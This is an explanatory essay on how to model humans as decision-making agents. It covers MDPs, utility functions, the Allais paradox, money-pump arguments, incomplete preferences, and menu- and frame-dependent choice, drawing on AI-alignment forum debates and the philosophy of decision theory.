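# Modelling humans as context-dependent agents, and how real human planning departs from the models

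## What an agent model is and what it is asked to describe

An agent model is a formal description of something that has goals and selects actions to serve them. Economists fit such models to shoppers and investors, psychologists fit them to people solving puzzles, and roboticists use them to build machines. In the most familiar model, a person has a single scale of value and chooses whatever scores highest on it on average. Other models let a person's preferences vary with the circumstances, break planning into pieces, or divide the person into several agents with their own goals. Which of these models describes a human being, if any does, depends a good deal on what the description is for.

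### A trip to the shop

*Hierarchical planning* (Charlie Steiner, 2020), a post on an AI alignment research forum, begins with the example of buying groceries. In principle, Steiner could model the whole world, work out the best response to everything that might happen, and then carry it out. He gives two reasons why he doesn't. He would have to decide in advance what to do for every possible arrangement of the shop, such as the peanut butter being on the second shelf or the third. He would also have to specify each response down to how hard to contract each muscle.

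Both demands quickly become unmanageable. Ten items, each on one of three shelves or sold out, can be arranged in 4¹⁰ ways, a little over a million. In *Life*, a conference talk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2012) calculated that sending ten commands a second to each of 640 muscles for a hundred years takes about 20 trillion actions. At that rate, an hour's shopping takes 23 million. His solution was that people make high-level decisions that each stand for a great many small ones, and that they plan the near future in detail and only sketch what comes later. The concern is an old one in economics. In 1955 Herbert Simon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, wanted an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms really have.

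The standard vocabulary for this kind of planning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a machine can learn what to do from rewards. Sutton and Barto define the terms in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a widely used textbook. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as being at home without tofu. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as walking to the corner shop. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of the world made up of states, actions and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. If the corner shop has tofu six days out of ten, then walking there leads to "tofu in the basket" with probability 0.6. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, which defines what the planner is trying to achieve. Here it might be minus one for every minute until the tofu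 is in the basket. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as trying the corner shop first and going on to the supermarket if it has no tofu.

An MDP is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto write this as a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. If it matters later that the shopper has already tried the corner shop, the state has to include that fact. Textbooks usually treat the rewards as part of the MDP. Steiner keeps them separate so that he can describe one model of the world serving different goals. This is more convenient for modelling people, who can use the same knowledge of a supermarket to buy dinner or to find a toilet.

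Suppose the corner shop is 5 minutes from home and has a 0.6 chance of having tofu. The supermarket always has tofu, and is 20 minutes from home and 25 minutes from the corner shop. Trying the corner shop first takes 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 15 minutes on average, while going straight to the supermarket takes 20. If each minute carries a reward of −1, the best policy is to start at the corner shop, with an expected total reward of −15. If the chance of finding tofu there drops below 0.4, going straight to the supermarket becomes the best policy, even though the shopper's goal hasn't changed. A neighbour who sees her walk past the corner shop therefore can't tell from that alone whether she dislikes the place or expects it to be out of tofu.

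A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose coming home with tofu is worth 10 to the shopper, tempeh 7 and nothing 0. A shop that is sure to have tempeh has an expected utility of 7. A shop with a 60% chance of tofu, and otherwise nothing, has 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she chooses the tempeh. Such numbers exist only if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Rewards are assigned to steps rather than outcomes, but if a whole trip from start to finish counts as the outcome, the sum of the rewards along the way is a utility. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, and they ask readers, as an exercise, to look for exceptions.

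These definitions don't require an action to be a muscle movement. Sutton and Barto count both the voltage on a robot's motor and the decision to go to graduate school as possible actions. They would treat a person's muscles as part of the environment, not the agent. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions lie at the pedals and steering wheel, at the tyres, in the twitches of the limbs, or in the choice of where to drive. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer, and they leave that question open. So the absurdities of Steiner's errand make it implausible that a single MDP covers everything at once in the finest detail, but they aren't evidence against MDPs in general. A model with ten states and actions like "go to the shop" is still a valid MDP, and someone could well have it in mind while looking for their shoes.

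### Three tasks for one model

A theorist might use a model of the shopper to predict what she will do, to state what she values, or to work out what she would do if she were improved in a specific way, such as by knowing more or reflecting for longer. These aims are easy to confuse because the same mathematics can be used for all three.

An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helps to distinguish predicting what someone will do from describing what she values. A shopper carries a shopping list while a detective follows her and writes down what she puts in her basket. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A predictive model is like the detective's list. If it predicted that she would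 buy tofu and she buys biscuits, the model was wrong. An account of her values is more like the shopping list. If she comes home without tofu, the mistake may be in her shopping rather than in the account. But an outsider's account of her values is still a guess at her list, and it can be wrong, since most of the evidence for it comes from what she puts in the basket.

*Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Lara Buchak, includes a case that shows how guessing people's values from their behaviour works and where it breaks down. A woman takes her umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain at 50% or more. One day, though she thinks rain is almost certain, she leaves it at home. To interpret the ordinary days, let w be how bad it is for her to get wet and c the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, and assume the umbrella keeps her dry. Carrying it is worthwhile when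 the chance of rain times w is at least c. Since she switches at 50%, c must be about half of w, so we can infer from her behaviour that she minds carrying the umbrella about half as much as getting wet.

The odd day doesn't fit, because when rain is nearly certain, leaving the umbrella behind means an expected loss of almost w to avoid a burden of only half that. Suppose she forgets the umbrella whenever she is running late. A model with the rule "50% or more, unless late" will then predict her perfectly. But as an account of her values, that model implies that she doesn't mind getting soaked on late mornings, which she would surely deny when she arrived at work. The simpler model, with c at half of w and no exceptions, gets her values right but mispredicts every late morning.

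The answer is different again for the improved version of her, although her values are the same. Suppose it rains in her town on only three in ten days with a 60% forecast. If she knew this, she would leave her umbrella at home on those days instead of carrying it as she does now. If the improvement also cured her forgetfulness, she would take the umbrella on mornings when she is running late and the forecast is 95%.

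Buchak calls the first two uses of decision theory descriptive and interpretive. When people depart from the theory in a predictable way, the descriptive theorist builds the departure into the model, while the interpretive theorist leaves it out because it doesn't reflect what the person believes and wants. To decide what to leave out, Buchak proposes finding the coherent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones and reading beliefs and desires from that. On her account, the closest set might be the one that changes the fewest preferences, the one that keeps the values the person would endorse in a clear-headed moment, or the one that best fits other facts about the person, including what they say. These criteria probably agree in the umbrella example, but they may not in Buchak's other example, a runner who is usually out at seven but occasionally sleeps through her alarm. If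 she oversleeps one day in ten, it looks like a lapse. If she oversleeps five days in ten, her behavior and what she says about running may support different conclusions about what she wants. Buchak also admits that the method can't by itself attribute truly inconsistent desires to anyone. One remedy she considers is to treat such a person as being of two minds.

Theorists also disagree about whether a utility function could state anyone's values. Some think the numbers track something in the person's psychology, such as the strength of a desire, while those Buchak calls formalists treat them as just a convenient way to write preferences down. Formalists can use the numbers to predict choices, but on their view the numbers reveal nothing beyond the preferences. Even if the numbers do track something psychological, the interpretive task requires people to have beliefs and desires that stay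 the same however a choice is presented. Buchak says that research on actual choices would undermine the attempt if it found none.

The third task is related to what Buchak calls the normative use of decision theory, which concerns what a person ought to prefer given her beliefs and desires. That use only makes her preferences coherent. Telling her the truth about the forecasts goes further, and making her more moral, which Steiner lists among the possible idealisations, goes further still. Steiner complains that utility functions are not much help here. We can write down a utility function for the idealised person once we have her, but it leaves out the process that produced her, which he thinks is the interesting part.

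In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviewed by Buchak (2009) under the same title, José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can do all these jobs. He divides the uses a little differently, into guiding one's own choices, assessing other people's, and predicting and explaining behaviour. He argues that the bare theory doesn't settle what utility and preference are, how finely to distinguish outcomes, or how choices at one time should constrain choices at another, and that each way of filling one of these gaps suits some uses but makes the theory unsuitable for others. Suppose a shopper will pay more for mince labelled "75% lean" than for the same mince labelled "25% fat". We should count two outcomes if we want to predict her choices, but we must count only one if we want to criticise them.

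Bermúdez concludes that no filled-in version of the theory can serve even two of the uses, and that because each use depends on the others, no version can properly serve any of them. Buchak is mostly convinced that no single version does everything, but she resists the last step. When we assess a decision, we also assess how the person set up the problem, and on Bermúdez's own account the person can't use the theory to deliberate about that. So a theory might be fit for assessing people without being fit to guide them. That seems right, and it means we can still take the obvious course of using different models for different tasks and making clear each time which task we are doing.

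### Two meanings of "context"

Two literatures use the word "context" for different things. In research on consumer choice, it refers to the circumstances in which somebody chooses. Simonson and Tversky (1992) used it for the set of options on offer, and noted that other researchers extend it to further features of the environment. *Context-Dependent Preferences*, which they published the next year, uses the word in the same sense: how attractive one product looks beside another often depends on whether a third is available. Steiner uses it for a small model, inside the planner, of part of the world. This model has its own states and actions, and the planner makes a plan within it.

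From here on, *choice setting* means the menu, wording and circumstances in which options are offered, and *context* means only the small model a person plans with. For a shopper choosing tofu, the choice setting includes the three brands on the shelf, their labels and prices, and the time of day. Her context may be a small model of the supermarket, with states like "in aisle four" and actions like "go to the till". Adding a fourth brand changes the choice setting but can leave her context unchanged. If she stops thinking about aisles and starts thinking about what to cook on Thursday, her context changes even though the choice setting is the same.

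### The questions

In December 2020 Steiner proposed describing people as *context agents*: planners that plan in one context at a time, and whose chosen action either acts on the world or opens another context with a new goal. He then put a series of questions about them, which run roughly as follows:

- Which context agent is a human being?
- If none is, which one corresponds to an idealised human trying to do good?
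- How do actual people deviate from context agents, or complicate the picture?
- Can one nevertheless infer the contexts that people use when they make certain kinds of plan?

He also asked a question about AI: what would it mean to give the idealised do-gooder to a superintelligence, when a context agent mixes having a goal with deciding how to pursue it? His list of questions copies those that he says already arise about utility functions, beginning with what the human utility function is and whether an idealised person might have one if actual people don't. He thought most of the answers to those older questions were "dismal and barren", and hoped that a messier model would do better.

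Steiner describes his interest as normative: he wants to use the model to understand human values, so in Buchak's vocabulary much of his task is interpretation. In the discussion under the post, he added a requirement that neither prediction nor interpretation quite covers. For his purposes, a model should resemble how people think they think, as well as how they do think, because an AI with the goal of doing good ought to make decisions in a way that matches our own understanding of doing good. A model could meet that requirement and still describe human psychology poorly. The third question depends most on which task the model is for. A deviation is an error to fix in a model meant to predict behaviour, but it may be only a lapse by the person if the model is meant to describe her at her best.

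## Whether a person can be given a utility function

Asking what the human utility function is assumes that there is one. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person has one exactly when her preferences meet four conditions. People seem to break at least one of these fairly often. Some philosophers argue that a rational person never would, but others dispute their argument.

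### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. Write X ≽ Y if a person likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, she strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, she is indifferent. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley states the axioms as follows in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a forum post signed EJT:

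- *Completeness*: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. She can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third thing into both lotteries doesn't change their order.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

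Continuity is harder to accept when Z is death. If the shopper prefers tofu to tempeh, and tempeh to being run over, continuity implies that she would accept some risk of being run over, perhaps one in a billion, to get tofu instead of tempeh. Many people would say that no dinner is worth any risk to their life, but they take such a risk when they cross the road to reach a better shop.

If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. We can find the numbers by asking her about gambles. We set tofu at 10 and nothing at 0. If she likes getting tempeh for sure exactly as much as a 70% chance of tofu and a 30% chance of nothing, tempeh is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 120, 90 and 20 would describe her preferences just as well as 10,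 7 and 0.

### The Allais choices

In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that challenge the independence axiom. A person chooses first between options A and B, then between C and D. The prize for each option depends on which of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
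| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because they would hate to miss out on a certain million. They also choose D, because an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance and five million is a lot more than one. Write u(1), u(5) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes. Choosing A over B requires

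u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), or 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), or 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

No numbers satisfy both. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so by independence they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who picks A over B and D over C is letting tickets 12 to 100 change her preference about the other eleven.

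AI researchers who infer people's preferences from their choices usually allow for random mistakes, but the usual way of doing so doesn't explain the choices above. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The algebra above shows that A's expected utility exceeds B's by exactly as much as C's exceeds D's. The model therefore predicts that the same share of people will choose A over B as choose C over D, so it can't produce a majority for both A and D, whatever the value of β.

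It is harder to infer people's values from the pattern. Buchak's search for the closest coherent preferences gives two equally close candidates here, because switching either choice would make the person consistent. A theorist could also restore consistency by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing", but would then have to say which redescriptions of this kind are allowed.

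### The argument from exploitation

Perhaps actual people break the axioms but an idealised person wouldn't. The usual argument for this is that anyone who breaks them can be made to pay for nothing. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an article on an online reference site, repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If she starts in San Jose and acts on each preference in turn, she pays for three taxi rides and ends up where she began. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends each of the four axioms with an argument of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The reasoning has the following steps:

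1. If a person's preferences break an axiom, then in some possible situation she will pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices were coming.
2. Rational preferences never lead anyone to do that.
3. So rational preferences satisfy the axiom.
4. If this holds for all four axioms, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem a rational person has a utility function.

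The taxi example doesn't establish the first premise, because the passenger could think ahead. In San Francisco, she knows that if she went to Oakland she would continue to San Jose, paying two more fares in total. She prefers San Francisco to San Jose, so she stays. She has paid for one ride to a city she likes better than the one she started from, so she hasn't really been exploited.

Philosophers have since built money pumps that work against people who reason backwards like this. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that the first of these relied on an implausible assumption, that the person would still trust herself to act rationally later, even at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. Their own version avoids this assumption. The classic pump also requires cyclic preferences, but Mongin (2012) points out in *The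 Extended Money Pump Argument* that preferences can fail to be transitive in other ways. For example, someone might prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C.

Thornley's objection is more basic. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that certain theorems show that any agent without a utility function is liable to choose a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses at all. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity from the start. The remaining arguments are the money pumps, and Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume that the person's preferences are complete. The writers' claim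 therefore depends heavily on whether there is a good pump for completeness.

Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete. Since the 1950s, theorists have doubted that rationality forbids such gaps, as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts. Bales, Cohen and Handfield call them "ubiquitous in ordinary life" in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*.

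In the pump, she swaps the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Her preferences allow both swaps but require neither, and she loses a dollar for nothing. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having turned down the egg, she would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and if she knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards, this policy protects her from every pump for completeness without ever making her act against a preference.

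Gustafsson answers this sort of policy with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open to the person. Once she has given up the egg, it can't be irrational for her to take the egg minus a dollar if it wouldn't be irrational for someone who had never owned the egg. Since the two swaps together are irrational and the second isn't, her mistake must have been giving up the egg. From this he builds a money pump in which her preferences compel her to lose money. Thornley sees no reason to expect an intelligent agent to ignore the options it has turned down when considering them would protect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and think the case counts against the principle even as a requirement of rationality. Thornley's side looks stronger, at least for humans, because people do remember what they gave up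 and it would be odd to call them irrational for it.

Thornley had to revise his policy, though. Suppose she turns down a guaranteed £50 for a gamble she prefers, wins only £10, and can then swap it for £49. Under the original policy, she must refuse, because £49 is worse than the £50 she turned down. After a commenter raised a case of this form, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

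Steiner also replied under the post, arguing that once an agent with gaps and a good memory has made enough choices, it will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. A woman who chooses the egg over the album has committed herself only to treating the egg as better than the album minus a dollar. She can still have a gap between the egg and the album itself. The dispute has continued in other posts. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, while Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers theorems to the contrary.

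Even a perfect money-pump argument would show only what a rational person's preferences are like. The shopper may be exploitable, so the argument couldn't establish that she has a utility function.

### What the numbers are attached to

Another commenter, Lucius, objected that decision theory deals only with behaviour, so it doesn't matter how an agent represents its preferences internally. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. We can't say whether this agent is being exploited until we have said what its preferences are about. It is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

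The simplest utility function for a person would assign a value to the state of the world at each moment. Steiner rejects this because the person would then want the world frozen in its best state forever. If the shopper's utility is the sum of the values of all the moments in her life, and the best of them is the first mouthful of Thursday's dinner, then her best possible life would be that mouthful, held indefinitely. We could avoid this by including in the state a record of what she has already eaten, so that repeats are worth less. But she may also care about keeping a promise, or about her life making sense as a story. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that rewards for single steps can capture such wishes only if each state includes everything relevant about the past. If states include that much history, we are no longer really assigning values to moments.

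The alternative is to assign utilities to whole histories of the world. This solves the problem of the frozen world, but it is far too permissive, because every agent then maximises expected utility for some utility function. For any agent, let π be its policy, the rule specifying what it does after every possible course of events. Assign a history a utility of 1 if the agent follows π throughout, and 0 otherwise. Following π then guarantees the agent the maximum utility of 1. This construction works for a rock as well as for Omohundro's taxi passenger and the person who chooses A and D.

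It follows that "she maximises some utility function over histories" can't be evidence of anything, because it would be true whatever she did. The construction also doesn't help us predict her behaviour, since we need to know her policy before we can write the function down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Supposing that she values apples more than oranges gives us some idea of what she will buy next week, but supposing that she assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases doesn't.

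The construction is plainly false as an account of the shopper's values. If she follows her usual policy, a history in which she comes home with tofu and one in which a bus hits her on the way both get a utility of 1, so she should be indifferent between them. She could refute this by saying which she would rather have. The construction therefore doesn't trivialise von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers all her preferences between lotteries, including lotteries nobody will ever offer her.

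It also doesn't show that every utility function is trivial. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this point in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, where there is no uncertainty and only the state of the world at some final time has value. Suppose an agent can move freely between three cities every day but always stays where it is. If it is in Oakland, staying is optimal only if no city is better than Oakland. The same is true in San Francisco and San Jose, so the policy can be optimal only if all three are equally good. It is therefore wrong to claim that this agent has a favourite city to end up in. If we added rewards or penalties along the way, such as a dislike of packing, staying could be optimal even for an agent with a favourite city. Wentworth and Lorell accept that with complete freedom to choose them, any policy is optimal for something.

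A utility function is informative about behaviour only if the theorist first restricts what it can depend on. But people care about much of what happens on the way to an outcome, as well as the outcome itself. This underlies Steiner's first complaint, that questions about the human utility function get uninformative answers. A function defined only on states of the world leaves out much of what people care about, while one that can depend on any history tells us little about what they will do.

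His second complaint, that utility functions leave out the process of idealising a person, is truer of some idealisations than others. Decision theory can describe the woman with the umbrella learning the truth about the forecasts, because only her probabilities change. To make her more moral, we would have to change her utilities, and the theory has no standard for which changes would be improvements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly criticise expected utility theory for covering how people should satisfy their preferences but not where those preferences should come from.

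### Rules as shortcuts

One way to defend the utility function is to claim that people care only about states of the world. On this view, apparent exceptions such as honesty, tradition and moral rules are shortcuts that a thinker with limited time would develop to reach good states.

A member of a small tribe might care only about outcomes. If she had to work out all the consequences of every action, a quicker thinker would beat her in any fight. But her surroundings are fairly stable, so she notices that some kinds of action nearly always turn out well or badly. Sharing food with the tribe turns out well. Killing a rival may help the killer at first, but he will probably face exile or lose his reputation. It's also bad for her when other people kill, since the tribe loses a worker and she might be next. So she remembers that murder is bad instead of working it out each time. She can likewise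 back someone's plans without checking them because he has proved trustworthy and competent. She ends up with something like a morality of rules and a morality of character, though she only wanted good outcomes.

The main evidence offered for this view is that people, when they reflect, give up traditions that no longer do any good and keep the ban on murder because they can see that it still does good. If people always did this, we could leave actions out of the utility function, and Steiner's first complaint would be much weaker.

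But it isn't clear that they do. A man who keeps a promise to a dead friend, when nobody would find out if he broke it, seems to care about the promise itself. A defender could say that he is following a useful rule in a case where it happens to be useless, or that he wants to avoid feeling guilty. But if some such answer is available in every case, the view doesn't rule out any behaviour, which was also the problem with the construction over histories. The story about the tribe also gets human history backwards, as its proponents concede, because instincts came before general reasoning. People feel satisfaction simply from following their instincts, and even if a rule began as a shortcut, they may have come to value it for its own sake.

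### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts before anyone writes down a utility function, with the assumption that preferences can represent a person's values. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. If the shopper picks tofu over beef, she may be thinking of the price, her health or the cow's welfare. All three reasons give the same preference today, but if the shop starts selling cheap lab-grown beef, we need to know her reason to predict what she will buy, or what she would want someone to buy for her. They conclude that people construct their preferences from their reasons and from concepts such as health, honesty or beauty.

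The paper gives two objections to putting a person's reasons into a utility function, with one term for health, another for price and so on. The first is that many of these concepts aren't simple features of an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped them do it. This seems to show that the function would be complicated, not that it couldn't exist. The second, more serious objection is that adding up the terms assumes there is always a rate of exchange between them. The paper's example is someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. She may have no answer to how much freedom is worth how much security, in which case there is no correct weight for a theorist to discover.

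They also doubt that even a very thoughtful person could live by a utility function, because finding the best choice under many such functions would take an impractical amount of computation. They still regard utility functions as useful approximations, partly because the functions are so compact. They present their paper as a broad critical review rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis.

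One proposed alternative to a single utility function is a model with three stages. A person first evaluates her options separately on each concept that matters to her, such as health or price. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has. How she weighs the evaluations can depend on the setting, so she may trade health against price at one rate in a supermarket and at another in a restaurant.

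## Preferences that change with the choice setting

If a shopper weighs health against price differently in a supermarket than in a restaurant, no single ranking of foods will fit all her choices. Economists have a simple test for whether a set of choices could come from one fixed ranking, and choices made out of politeness can fail it.

### Removing an option she didn't choose

A *menu* is the set of options a person can choose from. A *choice function* C assigns to each menu the option she picks, or several options if they tie. Dietrich and List (2016) give an example with fruit in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. Someone who picks the apple from {apple, banana, coconut}, the apple from any smaller menu that includes it, and the banana over the coconut is choosing as if she ranked apple above banana above coconut. If she instead picks the apple from all three but the banana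 when the coconut is removed, no ranking fits both choices, because the first requires the apple to rank at least as high as the banana and the second requires the banana to rank strictly higher.

She has broken *contraction consistency*, the condition that if she picks x from a menu, she still picks x after some of the other options are removed. If there are never any ties and we know her choice from every possible menu, this condition is enough for a single ranking to predict all her choices. We build the ranking by putting her choice from the full menu first, her choice from the remaining options second, and so on. Now take any menu, and let x be its highest-ranked item. When we ranked x, she picked it from a set that included everything on this menu, so by contraction consistency she picks x here too.

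The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. If her host offers a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If he adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Her choice between the small and medium slices depends on whether a large one is offered, even though she doesn't take the large one.

In a similar case, a polite guest's choices form a cycle. She takes a big apple over an orange because she prefers it, and she takes the orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she takes the small one and leaves the big one for her host. Her choices follow the same pattern as those of the taxi passenger who preferred each of three cities to another in a circle, but hardly anyone would tell her to change them.

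Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of internal consistency is confused, because we can't tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Learning from the menu, like good manners, is an innocent reason for breaking the condition. In an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook on game theory, a diner picks chicken when a restaurant offers chicken or steak, but steak when the menu also lists frog's legs, because they suggest a good cook. Suppose he assigns a utility of 6 to chicken however it is cooked, 10 to a good steak and 0 to a bad one. If he thinks there is an even chance that the cook is good, steak has an expected utility of 5 and he orders the chicken. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 80%, steak's expected utility rises to 8 and he orders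 the steak. His choices are consistent with the axioms, since the menu changed his beliefs and not his utilities. The guest, by contrast, learns nothing about the cake from the large slice.

### Redescribing the slice

The obvious defence of the guest is that we have described her options badly. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out, people care about whether it would be polite to take a biscuit, and politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. Taking a medium slice and leaving a bigger one for somebody else is therefore a different outcome from taking a medium slice that is the biggest on the plate. Suppose the guest ranks every polite outcome above every impolite one, and prefers more cake to less within each group. She takes the small slice when the only other option is the medium one, because only the small one is polite. When a large slice is added, the medium one becomes polite too,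 and she takes it.

Her choices can still be inconsistent under this redescription. If the host adds an extra-large slice, she should take the large one. If she went back to the small slice, she would be choosing "small and polite" over "medium and polite", after earlier doing the opposite.

If we instead include the whole menu in the description of each outcome, she chooses between "medium slice from a plate of three" and "small slice from a plate of three". These outcomes appear on no other menu, so her choices between them can't conflict with her choices elsewhere. Dietrich and List show that some ranking of the outcomes will then fit any choices she makes. Similarly, every agent maximises some utility function when outcomes are whole histories of the world.

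The philosopher John Broome illustrated this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a traveller called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying would be cowardly. He says he is consistent, since staying at home when he could have gone to Rome differs from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He ranks home (instead of Rome) first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home (instead of mountaineering). If we always accept this kind of answer, no pattern of choices would violate transitivity.

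Broome proposed two ways to stop this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people draw the distinctions they like, but require them to be indifferent wherever there is no good reason for a preference. Under either rule, Maurice's choices count as rational if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to climb mountains, and the guest's surely do. If someone took the small slice whenever the plate held an even number of slices, his choices would not count as rational unless he could explain why that mattered.

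Limiting how outcomes can be redescribed requires decision theory to take a view about which preferences are reasonable. David Hume held that no preference is contrary to reason on its own, and many decision theorists have wanted a theory that requires only that preferences be consistent with each other. Broome argued that such a theory is impossible, because without some limit on redescription any preferences can be made consistent. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticises attempts to save the requirements of rationality by describing outcomes more finely.

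James Dreier suggested in 1996 that Maurice's own concerns should decide the matter. Maurice may care about what he turned down, or he may just have failed to notice the circle in his preferences. We could ask him whether he would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, or go mountaineering. But nobody can offer him this choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning down mountaineering. We have to rely on what he says, so the evidence comes from outside his choices, as Sen said it must.

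How finely we should describe the outcomes depends on the task, as it did for the mince with two labels. We need to ask Broome's question, which distinctions Maurice has good reason to care about, only if we want to criticise Maurice. Broome's argument is a serious problem for a theory of rationality, but much less of one for an attempt to describe people.

### Choice with frames

Economists have tried to include the choice setting in the formal model so that they needn't redescribe the options for each case. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) let choice depend on both the menu, A, and the *frame*, f. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot paper and an online shop's default option.

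In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a person has a utility u for each option, and the default option gets a bonus β. Suppose a shopper values one brand of tofu at 5 and another at 6, and the bonus is 2. If the website has put the first brand in her basket, she leaves it there, because 5 + 2 is more than 6. Otherwise she buys the second brand. Her choices follow a ranking within each frame (here, which brand is the default, if any), but the ranking can change when the frame does. Salant and Rubinstein call this a Salient Consideration function.

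Some frames change a person's choice without changing her preferences. Suppose the shopper likes brand z best, then y, then x, but has time to look at only two brands. The shelf holds x, y and z in that order, and she looks from left to right, so she sees x and y and buys y. If the shop stops stocking x, she sees y and z and buys z. Removing a brand she didn't want has changed her choice, although her preferences and the number of brands she can consider stayed the same. She breaks contraction consistency, as the guest does, but she does so because the removal changed which brands she saw, not what she values.

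In this model, the guest's frame could be the size of the largest slice on the table. If the largest slice is medium, she prefers small to medium. If it is large, she prefers medium to small and ranks large last. These rankings reproduce her choices. They also cover a case that the menu alone can't describe. If the large slice is on the table but promised to someone else, her menu is only small and medium, yet she can take the medium slice without being rude.

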